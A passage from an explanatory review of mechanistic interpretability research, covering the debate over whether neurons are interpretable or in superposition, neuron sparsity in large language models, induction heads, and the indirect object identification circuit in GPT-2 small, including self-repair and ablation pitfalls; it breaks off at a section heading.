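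Leiphone adds that the signal from a front-facing car feeds both the car classes and the dog classes. This makes the dispute harder to settle, because later car neurons do receive input from the supposed dog neurons. If the car is in superposition, the pattern across the neurons identifies a car, whereas if Cammarata is right, it indicates only that something faces the camera. In that case, a dog looking straight at the camera should produce much the same pattern.

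The new analysis found that 4e:55 detects a V shape, a shared feature of the kind Olah and colleagues had ruled out. Leiphone lists the pointed face of a fox, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat among the things that excite the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels inhibit it. The whiskers in the old visualisations were a by-product of the method, which picked up details of cats and dogs because those animals are so common in the training data. The team's newer method keeps the generated image's activations close to those that real photographs produce.

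A shared shape proposed after the fact would be weak evidence by itself, since most pairs of objects have some shape in common. The neuron's responses to flames and wheels make the case stronger. A neuron that merely combined cats with cars would not be expected to fire for a flame, and wheels would probably not inhibit it, since most pictures of cars contain them.

### Retraining the network

According to Cammarata, the whole last layer of InceptionV1 looked incoherent because the architecture made the later layers overflow, and weak tools made the result look worse than it was. To test this, Cammarata trained a version of InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements that later designers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same. In this version, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easily interpretable.

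Part of the change from almost none to almost all must come from better tools, because Cammarata studied the new network with newer ones. But the architecture clearly matters too. When Cammarata retrained the original design and studied it with the same tools, its deep layers were still messy, though even the least legible neurons seemed to respond to related concepts rather than arbitrary ones. Calling a neuron "easily interpretable" is also a judgement that its pictures make sense together, which is a less demanding test than the drawn stimuli and hand-set weights researchers used on the curve neurons.

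Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all of them were broadly readable. If networks combine unrelated things in single neurons when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have been the hardest to read. The small versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had several neurons for specific cars.

Leiphone reports that in a more extreme experiment, Cammarata cut layer 3b, which contains the curve neurons, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten had a clear interpretation. One, for curves and rings, replaced ten curve detectors for different angles, and two others detected various kinds of circle.

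This is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks, because the theory does not predict that a network would pack many features into few neurons under those conditions. Superposition works only when few features are active at once, and the curve neuron 3b:379 fires in 11% of cases. If the layer's other features are about as common, roughly 50 of the original 480 are active at any one place in an image, too many for ten neurons to represent separately. The best a network can do then is merge or drop features. The 300-fold range of sizes is a better test because the deep layers of an image classifier contain much rarer features, such as particular breeds of dog.

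Leiphone also reports that SAE features responded several times more broadly than the neurons they were supposed to disentangle. Gorton's SAE features for layer 3b of the original network were about as selective as the curve neurons, so the result may depend on which SAE is used.

### Neurons that branch

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron acquires new meanings during training that grow out of its existing ones. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy" as well, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic, because it responds to both a pair of letters and a phrase without them.

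Each step follows from the one before, whereas superposition could just as well have paired "iy" with an unrelated word, such as one for a fish. Leiphone describes a longer chain in an image model, from yellow rapeseed flowers to other yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers, and finally broccoli.

As the broccoli example shows, a person can find a plausible path between almost any two concepts given enough steps, so a path reconstructed from a finished neuron is weak evidence of how it developed. Checkpoints from training are a better test because they show whether the neuron acquired its meanings in that order. The idea dates from a 2021 paper on CLIP's neurons, written before Cammarata had seen a neuron develop. Cammarata has since watched neurons develop over training and reports that the pattern held up everywhere.

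### Neurons in large language models

MLP neurons in recent language models are more complicated than those in InceptionV1. Each has two input vectors, g and u, and one output vector, w. For a residual stream x, the neuron's activation is

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

and the neuron adds a·w to the stream. SiLU is a smoothed ReLU, so g acts as a gate, and the neuron does little unless g·x is positive. When the gate is open, a has the same sign as u·x, and the neuron either adds w or subtracts it. These two cases can have unrelated meanings, so researchers describe the positive and the negative *pole* of a neuron separately.

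In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles do a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% combine two related jobs, and Cammarata could not yet explain the other 2–4%. Cammarata warns against taking the figures too literally, because they depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. The tools can also make a neuron seem to do more jobs than it does. One tool assigned the *Titanic* neuron several unrelated jobs because it used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come.

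A companion paper in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this *mixture-of-experts* model, each MLP block consists of many small blocks called experts. A router chooses a few of them for each token, and one further expert is always on.

The paper's first experiment tested how many neurons matter on each token. Tigges and colleagues kept the most strongly activated neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strongest activations, roughly the top 3% and the bottom 3% of its range.

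To find out what those strong activations do, the researchers traced the earlier neurons that cause each one and the later neurons that use it. They then grouped the results into *modes*, or distinct roles. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had a single mode or one with a far larger causal effect than the rest. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

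AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions by giving them to another model, the judge. The judge distinguished passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. For strong activations, it also predicted the neuron's value at each token. Replacing the ablated neuron's values with these predictions undid 73% of the damage that any such replacement could undo. Agents given the descriptions could also write text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

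The 95% result comes from the easiest test. Random text hardly ever mentions Colorado, so even a vague description such as "place names in the western United States" would score well. Simulation is harder because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires as well as when. The synthetic texts are good evidence that the descriptions capture what causes a neuron to fire, but like the feature visualisations of curve neurons, they cover only its strongest activations.

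### Checks on other models

All the sparsity figures in the paper come from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within it. In every family of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller *share* of their neurons. In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the *number* they needed went up:

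| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The figure for Goodfire's own model also depends on how neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, or 7.8%, but left the always-on expert untouched. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all of them together lowers the share needed to 12%. The basic finding still holds, since most neurons can be switched off on any given token with little loss in performance. But these corrections make a complete explanation of a single prediction look less attainable, because it would involve 286,000 neurons, too many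 for anyone to follow even if each were well labelled.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features, and they built a method for tracing these neuron circuits. In vision transformers, by contrast, circuits made of SAE features were much more faithful than circuits made of the same number of neurons, so the better unit may depend on the model and the method.

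Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest that neurons seemed incoherent partly because researchers looked only at what makes them fire. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and to text about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely, either for the program's name or for the evangelist's. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention John. In their sample, neurons added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once about 1% of the time or less.

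The John neuron's role is easy to state, even though the neuron would count as polysemantic under the usual definition. It also does not fit recursive generalisation particularly well, since neither text need have developed from the other.

### The objections

The essay drew wide attention, and most of the published criticism dates from before the November paper. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Potts also finds fault with the established approach, noting in his blog post *Methodological disaster zone* that SAEs do worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in language models and steering the models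 with them.

Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall state of interpretability. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, that the work is not a full solution, and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

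The November paper answers part of Potts's complaint, because it replaces impressions of neurons with predictions that could turn out wrong. It does much less to answer Hilton. If labelling a neuron is only a small part of understanding what the network does with it, 99.99% of a model's workings could still be unknown even when 90% of its neuron poles have one main job.

### Superposition in the residual stream

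Even if MLP neurons are mostly clean, superposition could still exist elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that transformers near the limit of their capacity use superposition to compress features in the residual stream, but not in the neurons.

One of Linsefors's reasons is that the residual stream needs compression far more. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons across its twelve layers, all writing to a stream of 768 dimensions, so their output vectors cannot all be orthogonal. Another reason is that each place where features overlap adds noise, and a network with superposition everywhere would accumulate too much of it. Correcting the errors would take up capacity, and Linsefors thinks this is probably not worthwhile. Linsefors also cites results from a method that splits a model's weights into simple pieces, where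 the MLP blocks had fewer active pieces than neurons.

This position reconciles much of the evidence. If it is right, SAEs trained on the residual stream address a real problem, while those trained on MLP neurons split up units that were already usable. But it remains an argument about what to expect from trained networks, and Linsefors offers it as a belief. The cases that Tigges and colleagues call genuinely polysemantic also show that some neurons do mix features, whatever the cause.

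### From readable neurons to a computation

Superposition in the residual stream would cause trouble even for someone who had a perfect description of every neuron. To read a circuit from the weights, as researchers did for curves, one needs the strength of the connection between neurons. In a transformer, neuron i in one layer writes the vector w_i to the stream, and neuron j in a later layer reads the stream with, say, its vector u_j. The direct connection between them, or *virtual weight*, is

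V_ij = u_j · w_i

In a stream with 768 dimensions, two unrelated directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 0.04 in size. If 1,000 unrelated neurons are active at once, their contributions to neuron j add up to about 1.1, even though most of them cancel. That is as large as the effect of one neuron whose output direction exactly matches neuron j's input direction. Training has presumably arranged the directions so that these accidental connections do little harm on ordinary text, but a person can't tell from the weights which connections are accidental.

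Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied these accidental connections, or *interference weights*, in a one-layer transformer they trained for the purpose (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). Some link parts of the model that are never active together on real text, so a large weight may suggest a relation that the model never uses. Anthropic's researchers had earlier seen many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku go unused in this way across millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues scored every virtual weight by how much it changes the model's outputs and by whether the change helps. Both scores require running the model on data, so the weights and descriptions of the parts are not enough to work out what the model computes.

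Facts are also hard to read from single neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still read them individually. But no single neuron holds the fact, and the answer depends on how the neurons combine. Attention heads also determine which tokens' information reaches a neuron, and a description of the neuron leaves that out.

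The descriptions also depend on the text that researchers used to obtain them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replies to both Goodfire pieces that people originally wanted to reverse engineer language models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet observed. A neuron with one clear function on ordinary text may have another on inputs that the corpus does not contain. Researchers found the Colorado neuron's rare tornado mode because their data included enough text about tornadoes.

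## Induction heads: copying a repeated sequence

One of the best-understood computations in language models needs only attention heads. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, the model predicts B. Elhage and colleagues found this computation in 2021 and named the head that makes the prediction an *induction head*. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

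### How two heads copy a token

A *previous-token head* in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it and writes the earlier token's identity into the current token's residual stream. In the text "Mrs Dursley waved and Mrs", if each word is one token, the head writes the identity of the first "Mrs" into the residual stream at "Dursley".

| Position | Token | Mark left by the previous-token head |
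|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | none |
| 2 | Dursley | follows "Mrs" |
| 3 | waved | follows "Dursley" |
| 4 | and | follows "waved" |
| 5 | Mrs | follows "and" |

The induction head is in a later layer. At position 5, it compares the current token, "Mrs", with the marks at earlier positions. Only position 2 matches, so the head attends there and copies that position's token, which raises the logit of "Dursley". Attending to position 1, which also holds "Mrs", would only have made the model repeat "Mrs".

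Separate matrices do the matching and the copying. If x_i is the stream at the current position and x_j the stream at an earlier one, the head's attention score is

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

A softmax turns these scores into attention weights a_ij that sum to 1, and the head adds Σ_j a_ij W_O W_V x_j to the current position's stream. The *query-key* matrix W_QᵀW_K therefore determines which positions the head attends to, and the *output-value* matrix W_O W_V determines what information it moves from them.

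After the previous-token head has written its mark, the stream at position j is roughly e(t_j) + P e(t_{j−1}). Here e(t) is the starting vector of token t, and P is the previous-token head's own output-value matrix. Putting this into the score gives the term

e(t_i)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K P e(t_{j−1})

In an induction head, this term is large when the current token t_i is the same as t_{j−1}, the token before position j. The token at position j has almost no influence on the attention, though it is the one the head copies.

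One layer is not enough because all the heads in a layer read the stream before any of them has written to it, so when they read position 2, nothing there records that "Mrs" came before "Dursley". A one-layer model can only learn fixed patterns of three tokens, which Elhage and colleagues call *skip-trigrams*. For example, a head can learn that "keep" earlier in the text makes "mind" likely after "in", and "bay" likely after "at". But the query-key matrix determines how much "in" attends to "keep", and the output-value matrix separately determines which tokens "keep" makes more likely, so the same head also promotes "keep … in bay".

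### Tests in a two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues worked out the circuit in a two-layer model without MLP blocks. As a hard test, they gave it a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, on which ordinary word statistics are useless. The induction heads still attended to the right places. Other researchers use the same idea to score heads. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) shows a model N tokens twice and computes

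I = 1/(N−1) · Σ a_{i, i−N+1}, for i from N+1 to 2N−1

which is the average attention from each repeated token to the token that followed it the first time. A perfect induction head would score 1.

The test on random tokens measured behaviour, so Elhage and colleagues also checked the weights. A matrix that copies should map each token mainly to itself and have positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In the induction heads, the eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive for both matching and copying. The researchers had chosen these heads by how strongly they connected to the previous-token head, but that strength does not depend on sign, so the choice did not guarantee positive eigenvalues. Positive eigenvalues show only that a matrix copies on average, so some tokens could be exceptions.

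The circuit is slightly more complex than the original paper suggested. After fixing a software bug, the researchers found that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. These two induction heads can presumably match on more than one preceding token.

### A sudden change during training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for induction heads in 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They proposed that these heads might account for most *in-context learning*, which they defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured this by the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token.

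In every model with more than one layer, this difference grew abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss). For most models this happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss briefly fell more steeply, leaving a bump in the loss curve. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

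The models' predictions changed as one would expect from the circuit. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

All this is correlation, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key k_j at one position with the key at the position before:

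k′_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

The model learns α during training, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. This change gives a head information about the previous token that an earlier head would otherwise have to supply. One-layer models with the change went through the sudden improvement, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. Induction is therefore close to the minimum a transformer needs for the improvement, but a large model may well have other mechanisms.

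Ablation gave the most direct evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning. In small models with MLP blocks, it removed a good deal, but the researchers called this only suggestive of a majority, because ablating a head also disturbs the MLP blocks that use its output. They did no ablations on the full-scale models. They also had only about 15 checkpoints for each of these models, so changes that happened at different times could appear simultaneous. Many kinds of cooperation between heads may become possible at the same moment, and induction heads may be just the easiest to spot.

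The measure is also a problem for the larger claim, because it only compares the loss at tokens 50 and 500. A large model gains its advantage over a small one mostly within the first ten tokens of a text, so the score misses it. After the sudden change, the score is about 0.4 nats for both a tiny two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters.

Olsson and colleagues found heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that copy random sequences and also match more abstract patterns. When a sentence reappears in another language, one head attends to the corresponding word. Another attends to earlier examples of the same category, such as a month followed by an animal, with about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. The same circuit could do this if it matched meanings instead of exact tokens, but nobody had traced it through the weights of a model that size.

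### Causal tests in larger models

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) supplies some of the missing ablations by removing all the induction heads from models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On artificial token sequences, the two smaller models fell to chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect on any of the models. This is good causal evidence that the models rely on induction heads for this task, but the task suits induction particularly well.

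*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) reports a causally necessary group of three to six heads in every model tested, the largest of which has 7 billion parameters. In a 124-million-parameter model, removing six heads cut accuracy on random A B … A sequences from 16.1% to 0.85%, while removing random heads from the same layers cut it to 10.6%. The result is less impressive for the three largest models, which got only 1–5% of these predictions right with all their heads intact.

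On ordinary text, other heads also contribute to in-context learning. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Removing function-vector heads did more damage early in a text, but the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position and eventually became larger in two of the models. Olsson and colleagues' claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning may therefore hold only at some positions in a text.

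### When the attention pattern misleads

Heads with the right attention pattern are easy to find, but they may not do the expected job on every task that seems to need it. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested whether they do in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE 1B-7B, which each have about a billion active parameters.

Two of the four tasks are most relevant here. Name completion uses prompts like "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". City recall uses prompts like "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in". The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Xu ablated a group of heads.

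| Task | Ablated heads | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Name completion | Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| City recall | Previous-token | −6 | −32 | −38 |
| City recall | Induction | −14 | −18 | about −6 |
| City recall | Random, for comparison | −8 | +6 | about −6 |

The published name-completion circuit of GPT-2 small includes induction heads, but removing them hardly affected that task in any of these models. Previous-token heads were essential to the task in Pythia but hurt performance in OLMoE. Their importance in Pythia apparently has little to do with supplying input to the strongest induction heads.

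City recall looks much more like induction, but every city follows the word "in", so a head that matches only the token before the city cannot distinguish Paris from Rome. It would have to match the name, which is three tokens before the city. That may be why the simple induction heads contribute only part of the answer, and in OLMoE contribute no more than random heads.

In Pythia, Xu also selected the five heads that attended most strongly to the relevant city. Removing them *raised* accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token of the text, and Xu thinks this other activity interfered with the task. Excluding such heads from the search produced a group that did help in Pythia, but in OLMo the same exclusion ruled out heads that mattered. Attention patterns can therefore identify candidate heads, but each candidate still needs to be tested with its own ablation.

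Removing induction heads may have had almost no effect partly because other heads compensated. Xu's threshold selected three induction heads in Pythia 1B, although the full circuit seems to have six. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that some induction heads in Pythia 160M grew stronger when others became weaker, which did not happen in Pythia 14M. Xu also tested only one trained copy of each model, so some of the differences between models may come from the random seed rather than the architecture or data.

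### In what sense the circuit is the same

Induction circuits in different models are most alike in what they do and when they form, and much less alike in where they are. Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* distinguishes five ways in which two circuits can be similar. They may have the same effect when ablated, appear at the same stage of training, lie at a similar depth, have the same internal connections, or occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so a location such as "head 2 of layer 4" can't generalise to another model.

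Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured previous-token attention in nine random seeds of each of four Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. This attention rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all of them. The training step alone accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention. In larger models, the rise began slightly earlier, was steeper, and reached a higher peak. The timing fits the circuit, since the previous-token head has to exist before an induction head can use it. But Trott did no ablations, and Xu's results show how much conclusions about a circuit can depend on them.

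The layer in which heads formed was less regular. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest previous-token head formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) studied all kinds of heads by retraining small models up to 50 times and matching each head with the most similar one in the same layer of every other copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of the matched heads' attention patterns fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. An optimiser with a different form of weight decay made the heads more consistent across copies, so this kind of universality depends partly on training choices that barely affect performance.

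Induction heads can even differ in how they connect to earlier heads. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 has another kind of induction head, which uses the position information that GPT-2 adds to the residual stream. At the second "Mrs", an earlier head attends to the *first* "Mrs" and copies its position, 1. The induction head shifts this to 2 and attends to that position. It copies "Dursley" as before and would pass the same test on random tokens, but it doesn't use a previous-token head.

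## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain, from input to output, how GPT-2 small completes an ordinary English sentence. This computation is longer than the one short operation that induction heads carry out. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". This task, *indirect object identification* (IOI), became the usual test case for new circuit-finding methods, so researchers have re-examined the IOI circuit more often than any other in a language model.

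A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any name that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads implement roughly this procedure. Each head in this circuit matters only at certain token positions, so the circuit contains 1.1% of the possible pairs of a head and a token position.

The team made its prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, with the two names in either order. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference averaged 3.56. The model does less well when the correct name is compared with every possible next word. The correct name had an average probability of 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%, presumably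 because it counted a prompt as correct only if the name was the model's top prediction.

### From the repeated name to the answer

The 26 heads fall into seven classes. The table shows what each class does on the example prompt.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | marks "went" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | signals that "John" is a repeat, and where it first stood |
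| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | signals the same thing |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | varies | mostly contributes when the name movers are missing |

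The computation starts at the second "John", where the duplicate-token heads attend to the first one. The induction heads get the same information indirectly, from what the previous-token heads stored at "went". An ordinary induction head would make "went" more likely as the next word, but in this circuit later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce this pointer.

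At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") put about half of their attention on the second "John" and copy the signal that the earlier heads left there. This changes the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John" and put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary". The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, so they raise the logit of "Mary".

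Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the logits with path patching. The patched activations came from prompts with the same wording but three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. They first looked for heads that directly affected the logits, then for heads that affected those heads' queries, and so on. They also tested the name movers' weights by passing the representation of a name through their output-value matrices. That name was among the five most promoted tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

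The S-inhibition heads could be signalling which *name* to avoid or which *position* to avoid. To separate the two, the team replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts where one or both signals were wrong. The results roughly fit a sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. The name signal t is 1 if correct, 0 if it is for an unrelated name, and −1 if it is for "Mary". Position matters more than twice as much as the name. With both signals reversed, the measured logit difference was −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". Adding text at the start of the prompt made no difference, which suggests that the position signal encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John" rather than their absolute positions.

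### Testing the whole circuit

To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over prompts with three unrelated names. The circuit's logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. The averages still carry the information that a name should come next, so the circuit explains how the model chooses between two names, but not why it predicts a name at all.

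Faithfulness turned out to be a weak test. A smaller circuit with 13 heads, and no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model. The team therefore added a test of *completeness*, which asks whether the circuit C and the model M still behave alike after losing the same set of heads K:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is the average logit difference. The score was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search for the most damaging sets found some with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mix heads from several classes, and the team could not say what the circuit was missing.

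The *minimality* test checks whether every head is needed. A head passes if, after some set of other heads is removed, removing that head too changes the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. All 26 heads passed, though 1% is a low threshold and several only just met it.

The MLP blocks stayed in place throughout these tests. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together brought the logit difference down to −1.1, so they clearly contribute something that the circuit leaves out.

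The 87% figure also depends heavily on how it is measured. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the specified tokens, which matches the original claim better, the median score was well over 100%. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points, so an average near 87% partly reflects high and low scores cancelling out.

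### Negative heads and copy suppression

The two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, make the correct answer less likely. (The first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero.) Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads hedge the model's predictions, because a confident mistake produces a high loss in training.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more general explanation of its behaviour. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for that word, which leaves more probability for "war". The paper calls this *copy suppression*. It occurs only when earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text.

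The head's weights support this account. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. For 96% of the vocabulary, when the residual stream predicts a token, the head's query-key matrix matches that prediction most strongly with an earlier copy of the token. When the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on web text remained, by their measure of changes in the model's predictions.

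On the IOI prompt, the negative heads suppress "Mary" because the name movers predict it and it has already appeared. This behaviour looks harmful only because the prompts were chosen so that copying an earlier name is always right. On other text, where the copied word is often wrong, the same behaviour lowers the model's loss, which a study limited to IOI could not have discovered.

The team also found copy suppression in GPT-2 medium and, in a weaker form, in Pythia models, but did not work out the mechanism there. It is also unclear why such heads develop. They may correct for early layers that copy too readily, or they may reduce overconfidence. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 reduces overconfidence, but they also report that removing its direct effect turned the model from overconfident to underconfident, the opposite of what one would expect.

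### Backup heads and the trouble with ablation

Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads began to write "Mary" to the output. Wang and colleagues, who had expected the circuit to fail, called the eight strongest of these heads "backup name movers". Only four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, and one tends to copy "John" instead.

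In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this *self-repair* again on their own prompts. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check whether this rise caused the repair, they removed the name movers again but held the backup heads at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

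Negative heads also contribute to the repair. They have less to suppress once the name movers stop predicting "Mary", and McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair to this. Backup heads attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more once the copying stops. It is still unclear what they respond to, because removing the direction that represents "Mary" from the name movers' output hardly affects most of them.

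Self-repair makes ablation scores misleading for both groups. The name movers seem unimportant because other heads cover for them, and the backup heads seem unimportant because they do little in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single heads in the intact model can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant head. They instead score each head h by

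(effect of removing h after the name movers are gone) − (effect of removing h from the intact model)

This ranking separated the eight published backup heads from the rest with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. The eight top-ranked heads also mattered more for the repair than the eight published ones, since holding them at their original outputs caused a loss of 0.90 instead of 0.57. The published list of backup heads is therefore incomplete.

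The choice between noising and denoising also changes which heads look important. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found that corrupting name mover 9.9 in a clean run lowered the logit difference by 0.29, which ranked it twelfth among all heads. Restoring its clean output in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head did. By contrast, corrupting the duplicate-token heads hurts performance on the task, but restoring just one has almost no effect because the other heads it works with are still corrupted.

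Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by 4.75. The heads outside the circuit help predict the right name while the circuit is intact, but push the output towards the wrong name once it is ablated. The damage from ablating a circuit is therefore a poor measure of how much it contributes to the task.

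Their results also cast doubt on the label "backup". Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect with or without the name movers. Head 10.2 fits the label better, since its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed.

Self-repair cannot come only from *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout was the cause, but *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found imperfect self-repair for many later heads of Pythia-1B on ordinary text, and Pythia's developers did not use dropout.

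### Prompts that break the rule

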